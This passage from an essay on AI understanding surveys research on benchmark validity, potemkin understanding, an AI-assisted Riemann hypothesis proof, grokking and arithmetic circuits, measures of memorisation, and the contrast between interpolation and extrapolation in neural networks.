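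These experiments settled a factual question without anyone first having to define comprehension. Someone who thought BERT had followed the arguments would have expected it to handle the negated claims, and it didn't.

Both failures also involve BERT, a tiny model by present standards, which had learned the quirks of one dataset by training on it. Tu and colleagues found in 2020 that models with more extensive pre-training did better on tests like HANS, apparently because they could learn from the few counterexamples in the training data. Si and colleagues reported in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) that GPT-3, which saw only a few examples in its prompt, lost less accuracy on such tests than models trained on the dataset. An LLM that answers Niven and Kao's questions without training on them can't have learned from them that "not" often signals the right answer. It may use other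 shortcuts, but BERT's failures aren't evidence that it does.

### Whether a test measures what its name says

Psychologists cannot observe a trait such as extraversion directly, so they have long had to ask whether a questionnaire measures it. They call this property of a test construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it for an AI benchmark as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure.

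One way to check a test's validity is to compare it with other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two conditions from psychology. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and they should be distinguishable from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The results from the hundred copies of BERT show that MNLI and HANS fail the first condition. If both tests measured a grasp of what follows from a sentence, copies with the same score on MNLI should not have differed by 66 points on part of HANS.

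Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that 78 per cent of the articles defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, so only about two benchmarks in five had a widely agreed definition. Some 53 per cent gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Some of these judgements are debatable, since two reviewers coding the same article agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference.

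The recommendations are more useful here than the percentages. One is to measure only the intended ability. A mathematics test that requires a particular answer format, for example, also tests whether the model can follow formatting instructions. Another is to avoid unrepresentative questions. Contestants in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, can't use calculators, so its problems use convenient numbers, and a model that does well on them may do worse with awkward numbers. A third is to state what does not count as the ability when people can't agree on its definition, for instance that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning.

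How to improve a test of understanding also depends on the account of understanding one adopts. If understanding medicine is an ability, MMLU's weakness is that exam questions cover little of what doctors do, and a broader set of tasks would help. On a model-based account, a broader set helps only indirectly, by making it harder to succeed without the right inner model. Someone who thinks understanding requires experience may agree that MMLU is a poor test but have no improvement to suggest.

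### Potemkin understanding

Many benchmark questions come from exams for people. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask what would justify giving the same exams to LLMs. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to rhyme when it had to use one, and then correctly judged that its words did not rhyme. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

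The formal definition starts with the set X of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions of a haiku and poems that might be haikus. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that assigns 1 to each text it treats as valid and 0 to the others. Only one interpretation, f\*, is correct. The set F_h contains every interpretation people might have, right or wrong, and F_l contains every interpretation LLMs might have.

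A keystone set S is a smallest set of texts that is enough to show that a person understands a concept. If a human interpretation f in F_h matches the correct interpretation f\* on every text in S, then f = f\*. An LLM has potemkin understanding if its interpretation matches f\* on every text in S but differs from f\* on other texts. Each text it gets wrong is called a potemkin.

Suppose people hold one of three views about haikus: that the lines have 5, 7 and 5 syllables, which is correct, that they have 5, 8 and 5, or that any three-line poem is a haiku. You can then test whether someone holds the correct view by showing them a 5-8-5 poem about trains and asking if it is a haiku. Only someone with the correct view would say no, since the poem counts as a haiku under both mistaken views. But an LLM might reject that poem and still accept any three-line poem that mentions cherry blossom.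 The question can't detect this mistake because it only rules out the ones people make, so a correct answer shows that a person knows what a haiku is but doesn't show that an LLM does.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are valid for LLMs if F_l = F_h, meaning that LLMs can interpret a concept in exactly the same ways people can. It would be enough for every LLM interpretation to be one that a person could have, so keystones would still be valid if LLMs could misunderstand a concept in only some of the ways people can.

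To look for potemkins, they chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), 9 ideas from game theory (such as Pareto optimality) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. They used the definition of each concept as the keystone, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. Each model then had to use the concept in three ways: classify examples, generate an example that met extra conditions, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept.

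The "potemkin rate" measures how often a model gives wrong answers about concepts it has defined correctly. It averaged 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate so that 1 would mean guessing, which means the models misclassified about 28 per cent of the examples. The other two figures are ordinary error rates, so the models got about 40 per cent of those tasks wrong.

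These are high rates for systems that can nearly always state the definition. It is less clear that they show a nonhuman kind of misunderstanding, because the study did not give people the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that the tasks are not too hard for people, and show examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make. But they chose those examples to illustrate such mistakes, so the examples can't show how common the mistakes are.

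Some of the tasks look hard. To generate an example of Pareto optimality, a model might have to fill a three-by-three table of payoffs so that no number repeats and an exact number of outcomes are Pareto optimal. Someone who understands the concept could still get this wrong. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, though each model had only nine. On psychological biases, where the tasks asked for a passage illustrating two biases but not a third, no model failed more than 27 per cent. This difference suggests that the score depends on the extra conditions as well as the concept, which Bean and colleagues warn against.

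Some of the right answers are also uncertain. For psychological biases, experts read posts from the Reddit forum "Am I Overreacting" and voted on whether the writer showed a given bias. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified about 41 per cent of these posts, but only about 9 per cent of the game theory examples, where the answers can be calculated. Perhaps it understands game theory better than psychology. A bias such as "naive cynicism" may also be hard to spot in a stranger's post, and competent readers may disagree about it.

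Another objection is that people, too, can recite a definition without being able to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues concede that we might not trust a student who states the quadratic formula until we had seen the student apply it a few times. They therefore added some correct classifications to the keystone and checked whether models that passed could answer ten more questions. This improved the results only modestly. However, if a model has to get all ten right, the standard is severe, because a model that answers each question correctly 90 per cent of the time would get all ten right only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power).

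The formal definition has a related difficulty. It requires f to equal f\* on every text in X, but people who understand haikus still miscount syllables now and then. If F_h includes people who make such slips, no short list of questions can guarantee that someone never makes one, so keystones don't exist. If F_h covers only what a person takes a haiku to be, keystones can exist, but slips should then be excluded for LLMs too. An error would be a potemkin only if it came from a wrong idea of the concept, and counting errors, as the experiment does, doesn't easily separate such errors from slips.

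A second experiment needs no outside answers because it compares each model with itself. Nine models each produced examples and non-examples of each concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether each item was an example. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were substantially incoherent, scoring 0.64 and 0.61 on a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing. Reasoning models from the same period were much more consistent, with DeepSeek-R1 scoring 0.04 and o3-mini 0.03.

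Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write new questions related to MMLU questions they had answered correctly, answer them, and grade the answers. Each model also had to write some subtly wrong answers, to catch models that approve everything. In about 31 per cent of cases, the grade did not match whether the answer was meant to be correct. The paper reports this as a rate of 0.62 and treats it as a lower bound on potemkins. It is a lower bound only if every mismatch comes from misunderstanding the concept. A mismatch also occurs when a model tries to write a wrong answer, writes a correct one by mistake, and then grades it as correct.

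### Whether newer models do the same

These failure rates were measured on old models, so quoting them as facts about the models of late 2026 would be a mistake. The closest later evidence comes from Mancoridis and Hitzig, who tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. They measured whether a model's answers were consistent with each other, not whether it could use the concepts it defined. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers it. Some models rewrote the question correctly but still picked another option.

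In the six tests that asked models to produce and then check examples or properties of a concept, average agreement ranged from 0.60 to 0.91, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some inconsistency remained. But GPT-4o, the most incoherent model in the 2025 study, scored close to the maximum on several of these tests, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on closely related ones. The two studies used different concepts and prompts, and GPT-4o can hardly have become more coherent between them, so such results seem to depend a good deal on how researchers ask the questions.

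Consistency may not be desirable, either. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models more often repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, even after allowing for the models' scores on a medical exam. The association held across the ten models, a small sample, but not across concepts within a model. A system can be perfectly consistent by applying the same wrong idea of triage every time, and one that approves whatever it has written will also look consistent.

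*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found errors that are harder to interpret. It tested models on altered definitions, and 69 of these fooled every model. Most of the 69 had a piece missing. One definition of "conversational" no longer mentioned that the interaction is between a user and a system, which people could also easily miss, according to the study. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted an incomplete definition while supplying the missing part in its own reasoning. This is nearly the reverse of a potemkin, since the model apparently had the right idea but still gave the wrong verdict.

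Whether current models misuse concepts they can define, and whether they do so more often than people, are factual questions. Researchers could answer them by giving the 2025 tasks to new models and to a group of people. The general argument would still hold even if the new models made no mistakes, because we can't safely assume that a test which shows that a person understands a concept also shows that a machine does. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell expresses a similar view. She describes AI as a form of "alien intelligence" and proposes studying it with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals.

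### Proofs as evidence of understanding

Mathematics is the hardest case for anyone who thinks ability is not enough for understanding. In 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős, solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, and settled many lesser questions. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checkers.

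The usual complaints about benchmarks mostly don't apply here. Models could not have memorised the answer, because no proof had been published. A cue like the word "not" is no help, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. Luck is not a serious explanation either. A program that tried every possible text in turn would eventually find a proof, and nobody would say it understood number theory, but it would take far longer than the age of the universe. Something in the system must have guided the search very well. The proof doesn't show what that was, which is what matters on a model-based account.

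Much of the public argument about understanding has been about whether *people* understand the proof, which is a different question. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that mathematicians were struggling to follow it because Alpöge had released no version in ordinary language. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something people can share and learn from, and that the AI proofs have not given people such insight. In both articles the target of understanding is the proof and the system is the mathematical community, so someone could agree with both and still think that Claude understands a great deal.

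De Toffoli and Duede write that for most of the history of mathematics, nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the main ideas that make it true. If that were still so, the proof would show that Claude had grasped them. But machines may now be able to prove theorems without grasping those ideas, or Claude may have grasped them and the Lean code fails to convey them. The fact that the code is unreadable doesn't help decide between these possibilities, since a person can understand a theorem and write it up badly. The proof's length is poor evidence too. According to Landymore, Alpöge admitted that he made it long partly as a joke and expected most of it to turn out to be unnecessary.

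The people closest to the work have described what Claude did without saying that it understands. In August, when Claude had obtained only a partial result, Anthropic wrote that such models can extend the reach of mathematicians' ideas in surprising ways, which is a claim about ability. In the announcement quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026), Alpöge says he discovered the proof "working with Claude" and was amazed by what he saw. Mitchell's remarks about alien intelligence came three months before the proof and concern how AI works rather than how much it can do, so she could accept every theorem of 2026 without changing her mind, as long as the machines found them in a nonhuman way.

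Alpöge's phrase also leaves open whether the system that is supposed to understand is Claude alone or Claude together with Alpöge and Lean. Lean can reject many bad attempts at a step before accepting a good one, so the combination could be far more reliable than Claude alone.

If a person proved the Riemann hypothesis, the proof would be an excellent keystone, and no one would also give them an exam in number theory. A proof by Claude would certify its understanding only if Claude could not prove the theorem while misunderstanding it in some way that no person would. Further questions could test this. Chen and colleagues mention the philosopher James Woodward's idea that to grasp something is to be able to say what would happen if things had been different. The Davenport-Heilbronn function resembles Riemann's in important respects, but the corresponding hypothesis is false for it, so someone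 who understood the proof should be able to say where it would fail for that function. If Claude's critics and admirers disagree about whether it could do this, they disagree about a fact. A critic who would deny that Claude understands however well it answered must require something besides ability, such as a certain kind of inner model or experience, and would have to specify what that is.

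## Memorising versus generalising

People who doubt that AI systems understand anything often suggest that a system may have memorised its right answers during training. A pupil may know by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 and have no idea what multiplication is. If the same pupil works out 7 × 58 without having seen it before, we conclude that they know something about multiplying. A correct answer therefore seems to show some understanding only if it wasn't memorised.

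In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case of memorising, a machine now called Blockhead that behaves intelligently only because it contains a massive table of inputs and suitable outputs. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, observe that sceptics in effect treat LLMs as real-world approximations of Blockhead. Freeborn counts the contrast between memorising and generalising among the proxies for understanding, because a system that has learned real regularities should do well on new cases of the same kind.

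### Networks that can fit nonsense

Sceptics once had a theoretical reason to expect networks to memorise. A network with more parameters than training examples can, in principle, use a separate parameter for each example. A model's training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong. Its true risk is the probability that it gets a randomly chosen new example wrong, which engineers estimate from the test data. The difference between them is the generalisation gap. Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical account of how machines learn from samples, guarantees a small gap, with high probability and enough data, if the learning method chooses from a sufficiently simple class of models, meaning one that cannot fit every possible dataset. When a network did well on new cases, the natural explanation was that something had limited its flexibility.

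Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this explanation by training networks on pictures with random labels. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes such as cats, frogs and trucks, and relabelled every training picture at random, so a frog might be labelled a truck. The labels no longer had anything to do with the pictures, so a network could get them right only by storing them. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three kinds of network, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

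| Network | Real labels: training | Real labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only slightly longer than usual. They could also fit pictures made of random dots. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted about a million random labels with 95.20 per cent accuracy, although nobody had adjusted its settings for the task.

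These results rule out limited flexibility as the explanation. If the networks had been inflexible enough for the theory to guarantee a small gap, the gap would have been small on random labels too, because the guarantee holds for any data, but it was about 90 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also considered regularisation, techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. When they switched off two such techniques, Inception's test accuracy on real labels fell only from about 89 to 86 per cent, so regularisation helped a little but could not be the main reason for the network's success.

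The theory itself still holds. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, it consists of theorems, which no experiment can contradict. The theorems state when a learning method is guaranteed to generalise, and a method can still generalise without that guarantee.

The experiment undermines two quick arguments in the debate about understanding. One is that a network with room to memorise everything must have done so, and the other is that a perfect score on the training data is a sign of mere memorisation. Inception had the room and the perfect score, yet it classified 86 per cent of new pictures correctly. It may have relied partly on shortcuts, such as the grass behind a cow, but it cannot have looked up the answers, because the pictures were new. The experiment also shows why it matters to specify the system. "The same network" here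 means the same design, trained twice. The two runs ended with different parameters, and only one produced a network that could recognise what new pictures showed.

Double descent is a further surprise. Statisticians expected test error to follow a U-shaped curve as models grow, because small models miss the pattern, medium-sized ones capture it, and large ones also fit the noise. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues reported that test error often rises only until the model is just large enough to fit its training data perfectly, then falls as the model grows further, sometimes below its earlier minimum. A common explanation is that many different models fit the data at that size, and that training tends to find the simplest of them. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that training has such preferences but find the explanation incomplete, because they know of no theorem that connects a single model's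 simplicity with generalisation. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of models.

### Adding on a clock with 113 hours

Researchers have worked out in detail what one small network learned when it stopped relying on memory. Its task was addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock numbered 0 to 112. For example, 110 + 5 gives 2, because the count returns to 0 after 112. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, on 30 per cent of the pairs, or about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

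The network soon got every training pair right and did badly on the rest, as one would expect of a lookup table. The researchers kept training it on the same pairs. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its test accuracy rose steeply to nearly 100 per cent. This late jump is called grokking, after a word the novelist Robert Heinlein invented for deep understanding. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

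Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the trained network was doing. It had come to represent each number as a rotation:

1. The network turns each number into an angle. On the simplest version of the clock, each hour is 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees, so 110 becomes 350.4 degrees and 5 becomes 15.9 degrees. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle.
2. It combines the two rotations using formulas from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The total is 366.4 degrees, which is the same position as 6.4 degrees.
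3. For each possible answer c, it rotates back by the angle for c and takes the cosine of what remains. A cosine is largest, at 1, when the angle is zero. The angle for 2 is 6.4 degrees, so the answer 2 gets the highest score.

However, the wrong answer 3 would score 0.998 on that simplest clock, almost the same as the right answer's 1. The network avoided this problem by adding the scores from five faster clocks, on which each hour turns the hand 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as far. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour 3 scores about −2.

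The evidence for this account is unusually good. A formula containing only the five clocks accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five from the output made the network's predictions much worse, while removing everything else improved them. Other networks may solve the task differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found an alternative method, which they called "pizza", and that one network can contain several methods in parallel.

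The network changed gradually on the inside, although grokking looks sudden from test accuracy alone. For about the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. From then until about pass 9,400, it developed the rotation method and came to rely on it even for the training pairs, but its results on new pairs stayed poor. Test accuracy jumped only in the next stage, as the remains of the memorised solution disappeared.

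Weight decay helps explain why the network gave up a solution that already got every training pair right. This form of regularisation shrinks every parameter a little at each step, so large parameters persist only if they keep reducing the error. The rotation method fits the training pairs with smaller parameters than the memorised solution, so weight decay favours it. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise treats training on this task as a competition between a memorising mechanism and a generalising one. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, less weight decay delayed grokking, and grokking never happened without weight decay or some other regularisation. Zhang and colleagues' picture classifiers generalised well without regularisation, so how much it matters depends on the task.

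A network need not memorise before it generalises. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers of many sizes on division modulo a prime number. They measured how long each size took to generalise and how long it took to memorise an equal amount of random data. Larger networks memorised much faster. When memorising was quicker than generalising, networks tended to memorise first and grok later, although this pattern did not begin exactly at the size where the two times were equal. Smaller networks generalised with no delay, even when they had more than enough capacity to store all the training answers. Which solution appears first therefore seems to depend partly on how quickly the network can learn each one.

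### Why little is left to dispute about the clock

Before the jump, the network gets almost no new pairs right and relies mostly on stored answers. An ability-based account and a model-based account both imply that it does not understand addition modulo 113. By the end of training, it gets nearly every new pair right, using a method that reflects how the numbers are related. Both accounts then support saying that it understands this narrow target. Beckmann and Queloz describe such a change as the arrival of "principled understanding". A sceptic who rejected that phrase would be disagreeing only about a word, unless they also expected the network to fail on some pair or doubted that the rotations were there.

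The two accounts briefly diverge around pass 8,000, when much of the rotation method was in place but the network still failed on new pairs. The network could already count as having some understanding on a model-based account, but not on an ability-based one. This resembles Chen and colleagues' example of a person whose brain encodes Newton's law but who keeps misapplying it. But here people on both sides can say exactly what the network has and what it lacks, so their disagreement need not last long.

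Their agreement at the end also depends on the experiment's design. A lookup table of all 12,769 answers would score 100 per cent without any method for working them out, and on an ability-based account it would be hard to deny that the table understands so small a subject. The researchers can rule out the possibility that the network was given such a table because they know which pairs it was trained on.

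### Arithmetic by many partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found neither stored answers nor a general method in four language models (two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J), although the clock suggests that a network must have one or the other. They gave the models short problems such as 226 − 68 and traced which parts of each model affected the answer. Most of the calculation needed only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent of them. A neuron is one of the individual numbers that a layer computes.

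Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even or one of the numbers falls within a certain range. None of them can do the sum alone, but together they could. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another raises those from 140 to 160, and a third raises those ending in 8. The only number whose score all three raise is 158, which is the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

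The researchers tested the explanation by switching neurons off. Removing all the neurons for one type of pattern lowered accuracy on problems with that pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and had less effect on other problems. They also tested versions of Pythia saved during training, and removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. The model had therefore not replaced its partial rules with a better method as training went on. Llama 3 had relevant rules even for the problems it got wrong, but they gave the right answer slightly less support than on problems it got right.

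Whether this counts as memorising depends on what one thinks the models would have to memorise. They had not stored the answer to each sum, and the rules apply to sums that never appeared in training. But the rules are narrow and numerous, and *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* describes them as memorised even though it concludes that the models do not rely on memorisation. The two claims are consistent, because the models could have memorised rules without memorising sums. Two people could therefore accept every measurement and still disagree about whether to call this memorising.

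The rules also differ from the shortcuts that BERT used. The word "not" had nothing to do with why an argument was right, whereas 226 − 68 does lie between 150 and 180. On an ability-based account, the models understand arithmetic with small numbers fairly well but imperfectly. The answer is less definite on a model-based account. Its defenders would have to decide whether many true fragments amount to a representation of subtraction, which is a choice about the account that examining more neurons won't settle.

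Some factual questions also remain. The people who sorted the neurons chose the categories, and they may have missed some order that people don't easily recognise. The models also read a number such as 226 as a single token, so they could not work digit by digit as children do. A model that reads single digits might have learned another method. The study covers only models from 2024 or earlier that had to answer in one step. A current reasoning model can write out the carrying and borrowing, so the findings are a poor guide to how well it does arithmetic.

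The idea that one model can work in several ways does carry over to LLMs. Beckmann and Queloz argue that sophisticated mechanisms in LLMs exist alongside crude ones, and recommend asking which of them is at work in a given task. It made sense to ask whether a network that only added modulo 113 memorised or generalised. But an LLM may recite one text and reason about another, so the question has to be asked about a particular task.

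### Three ways to decide what a model has memorised

Even when the task is specified, people may disagree about what counts as memorising. Researchers use at least three definitions, and the same text can count as memorised under one but not another.

The most familiar definition of memorisation is verbatim extraction. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) counts a string as extractable if the model reproduces it exactly when given a passage that precedes it in the training data and made to choose the likeliest token each time. If the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", and the model completes "My phone number is" with that number, the number is extractable. By this standard, the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data.

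The result depends on the prompt. In a sample chosen to include many duplicated texts, GPT-J completed 33 per cent of passages when given 50 tokens and 65 per cent when given 450. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that GPT-2 continued "3.14159" with the first 25 digits of pi, but produced 824 digits when the prompt also mentioned the number e and gave its first digits. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) places related or unrelated documents before a passage to test whether memorisation depends on the passage alone.

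Vitaly Feldman uses a definition based on removing one example. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), he compares how likely a learning method is to get an example right when that example is in the training data with how likely it is when somebody has taken it out:

mem = Pr(right, trained with the example) − Pr(right, trained without it)

If a network labels a picture of an odd-looking bird correctly 95 per cent of the time when the picture is in its training data and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't, the score is the difference, 0.75. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when the score exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5.

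Feldman's main result casts doubt on this contrast, because he argues that a learner often has to memorise to generalise well. Many kinds of thing are rare, and a dataset may contain only one picture of a particular species from a particular angle. The learner cannot distinguish an outlier from the only sample of a kind that will turn up again, so if it ignores all such pictures, it will get that kind wrong later. In a worked example with 50,000 kinds of item, 50,000 samples and frequencies like those of words in a language, about 17 per cent of the samples are the only one of their kind, and a learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than necessary. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare cases can also help a model deal with new combinations of them. The argument for memorising assumes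 that the rare cases cannot be predicted from the rest of the data. Where a general rule covers everything, as on the clock, a learner that finds the rule no longer needs the examples.

A more recent definition measures memorisation in bits, the units of information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object that a model can produce a text without having memorised it. Suppose the training data include the question "What is 2^100?" with its 31-digit answer. A model that can multiply might give the answer without ever having seen it. They therefore compare the trained model with a reference model, which stands in for general knowledge of the kind of data in question. What counts as memorised is the extra information that the trained model has about a text:

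memorised bits = bits needed to encode the text using the reference model − bits needed using both models

If encoding a sentence takes 100 bits with the reference model alone and 30 with the trained model as well, the trained model has memorised 70 bits of the sentence. Morris and colleagues count the rest of the trained model's information about the text as generalisation.

Random strings contain no pattern, so everything a model retains about them is memorised. Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models on such strings until the amount memorised stopped rising, and estimated that these models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. The figure varies between networks, and Song and Ye obtained 0.785 for theirs with a related method. If the 3.6 estimate holds for a model with 8 billion parameters, that model can store about 29 billion bits. Models of that size now train on some 15 trillion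 tokens, or about 500 tokens for each bit they can store, so they could memorise only a tiny part of their training data.

That agrees with Freeborn's judgement that verbatim memorisation is very rare relative to what models do overall. But a model can still memorise particular texts extensively, because 29 billion bits is enough to store some whole books. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis in which researchers could reconstruct certain copyrighted books almost completely from openly available models.

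### A licence that is memorised and not memorised

The MIT License is a short legal notice that programmers copy into their software, so it appears many times in training data. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* reports that GPT-2 could reproduce all of it, so GPT-2 had memorised the licence by the standard of verbatim extraction.

On a definition like Feldman's, the model had not memorised the licence. If one copy were removed and the model retrained, thousands of others would remain, and the model would reproduce the licence as well as before. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measured this effect for news articles and other texts by training 400 models on each collection, each on a random quarter of the documents. A score of 1 would mean that the model predicted every word when trained with the article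 and none when trained without it. A stock market article built from a standard template scored only 0.036, because near-copies of it stayed in the data. An unusual article in capital letters scored 0.65.

Morris and colleagues' measure would probably give the same result as Feldman's here, for a different reason. A reference model trained on a wide range of text would have learned the licence too and need few bits to encode it, so little would be left for the trained model to have memorised. The measure would count the rest as generalisation, even though the model is reciting a legal notice word for word.

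People who define memorisation differently can agree about what GPT-2 can do and what would happen if one copy of the licence were missing from its training data. By Chalmers's test, a dispute over whether the licence is "really" memorised would therefore be verbal. The choice of definition can still matter, as it does for "torture". A publisher whose book a model can recite is harmed no less because the book appeared in the training data a hundred times. For someone who wants a single medical record removed, the effect of removing one example is more relevant.

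Some of the disagreement is factual, however, and recent work has made progress on it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) accept Morris and colleagues' point that a model can produce a text without having memorised it, but they maintain that extraction can still be evidence of memorisation. They propose comparing each training passage with similar passages that the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia entries written after its training ended. The training passage counts as memorised only if the model gives it a higher probability than nearly all of these controls. With 999 controls, an unseen passage from the same source would receive a higher probability than all of them only about once in a thousand times.

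The comparison changes some results. OLMo 2, a model whose training data are public, exactly reproduced the next ten tokens for 7.5 per cent of the Wikipedia passages it had trained on and about 1.8 per cent of those it had not, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. Cooper and colleagues used optimised prompts to make Llama 2 produce a famous saying by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same method also produced a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained, so success with the Gretzky line could not show that the model had memorised it. The comparison also revealed memorisation that extraction misses, because some passages from books were far more probable than the controls but still too improbable for anyone to expect the model to produce them.

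The MIT License would presumably pass this test, since a model would give a newly written licence a much lower probability. But that would not tell us whether the model understands the licence, just as reciting a poem doesn't show whether a person understands it. A better test of understanding would be to add a clause forbidding commercial use and ask whether a company may now sell the software. A model that had only stored the wording would have no basis for changing its answer. But a model could change its answer for the right reason and still have memorised the original.

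## Interpolating versus extrapolating

A system that has not memorised its answers may still succeed only on cases close to the ones it learned from. In 1997 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained small neural networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns whatever number it is given. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, reports that the networks learned the function from even numbers such as 2, 4, 8 and 12 and got some new even numbers right, such as 6 and 14, but failed on every odd number. Given 15, for example, they returned 14.

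The networks received each number in binary, with one input per digit. In five binary digits, 14 is 01110 and 15 is 01111. Every even number ends in 0, so the correct last output was always 0 during training. When the networks received 15, they copied the first four digits and put a 0 at the end. Adding more units or more layers did not help.

Marcus concluded that such networks can interpolate, or handle new cases that lie among their training examples, but cannot extrapolate beyond them. Freeborn describes this as the prevailing folk theory of deep learning. The distinction seems relevant because interpolation can require very little understanding. Suppose LOOK-UP's table gives 19.6 metres for a fall of two seconds and 44.1 metres for three. Someone who knows nothing about gravity can estimate the distance for 2.5 seconds by averaging the two, which gives 31.9 metres, close to the formula's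 30.6. But knowing the formula helps when predicting a ten-second fall from a table that stops at three seconds.

### Why the networks failed on odd numbers

The even numbers fit two rules equally well: copy every digit, or copy the first four and write 0. People choose the first rule because they notice that each output position matches an input position and expect the last digit to work like the others. The networks had no such information. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) points out that many tasks have no obvious match of this kind. If the inputs were pictures of digits and the outputs were categories, there would be no single identity function to find.

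*Extrapolation in NLP* (Jeff Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues, 2018) confirmed that a simple one-layer network learned the even numbers and failed on the odd ones, then found several small changes that let networks succeed. One was to represent the digit 1 as the number 0 and the digit 0 as the number 1. The paper calls this "a cheap hack", because it works only if a single digit stays constant in the training data. Another was to use a convolutional network, which applies the same calculation at every position, so whatever it learns about the first four digits carries over to the fifth. A third was to turn each row of digits into a single quantity before training. Every odd number except 31 then falls between two even ones, as 15 falls between 14 and 16, and a straight line fitted to the even numbers gives the right answers for the odd ones.

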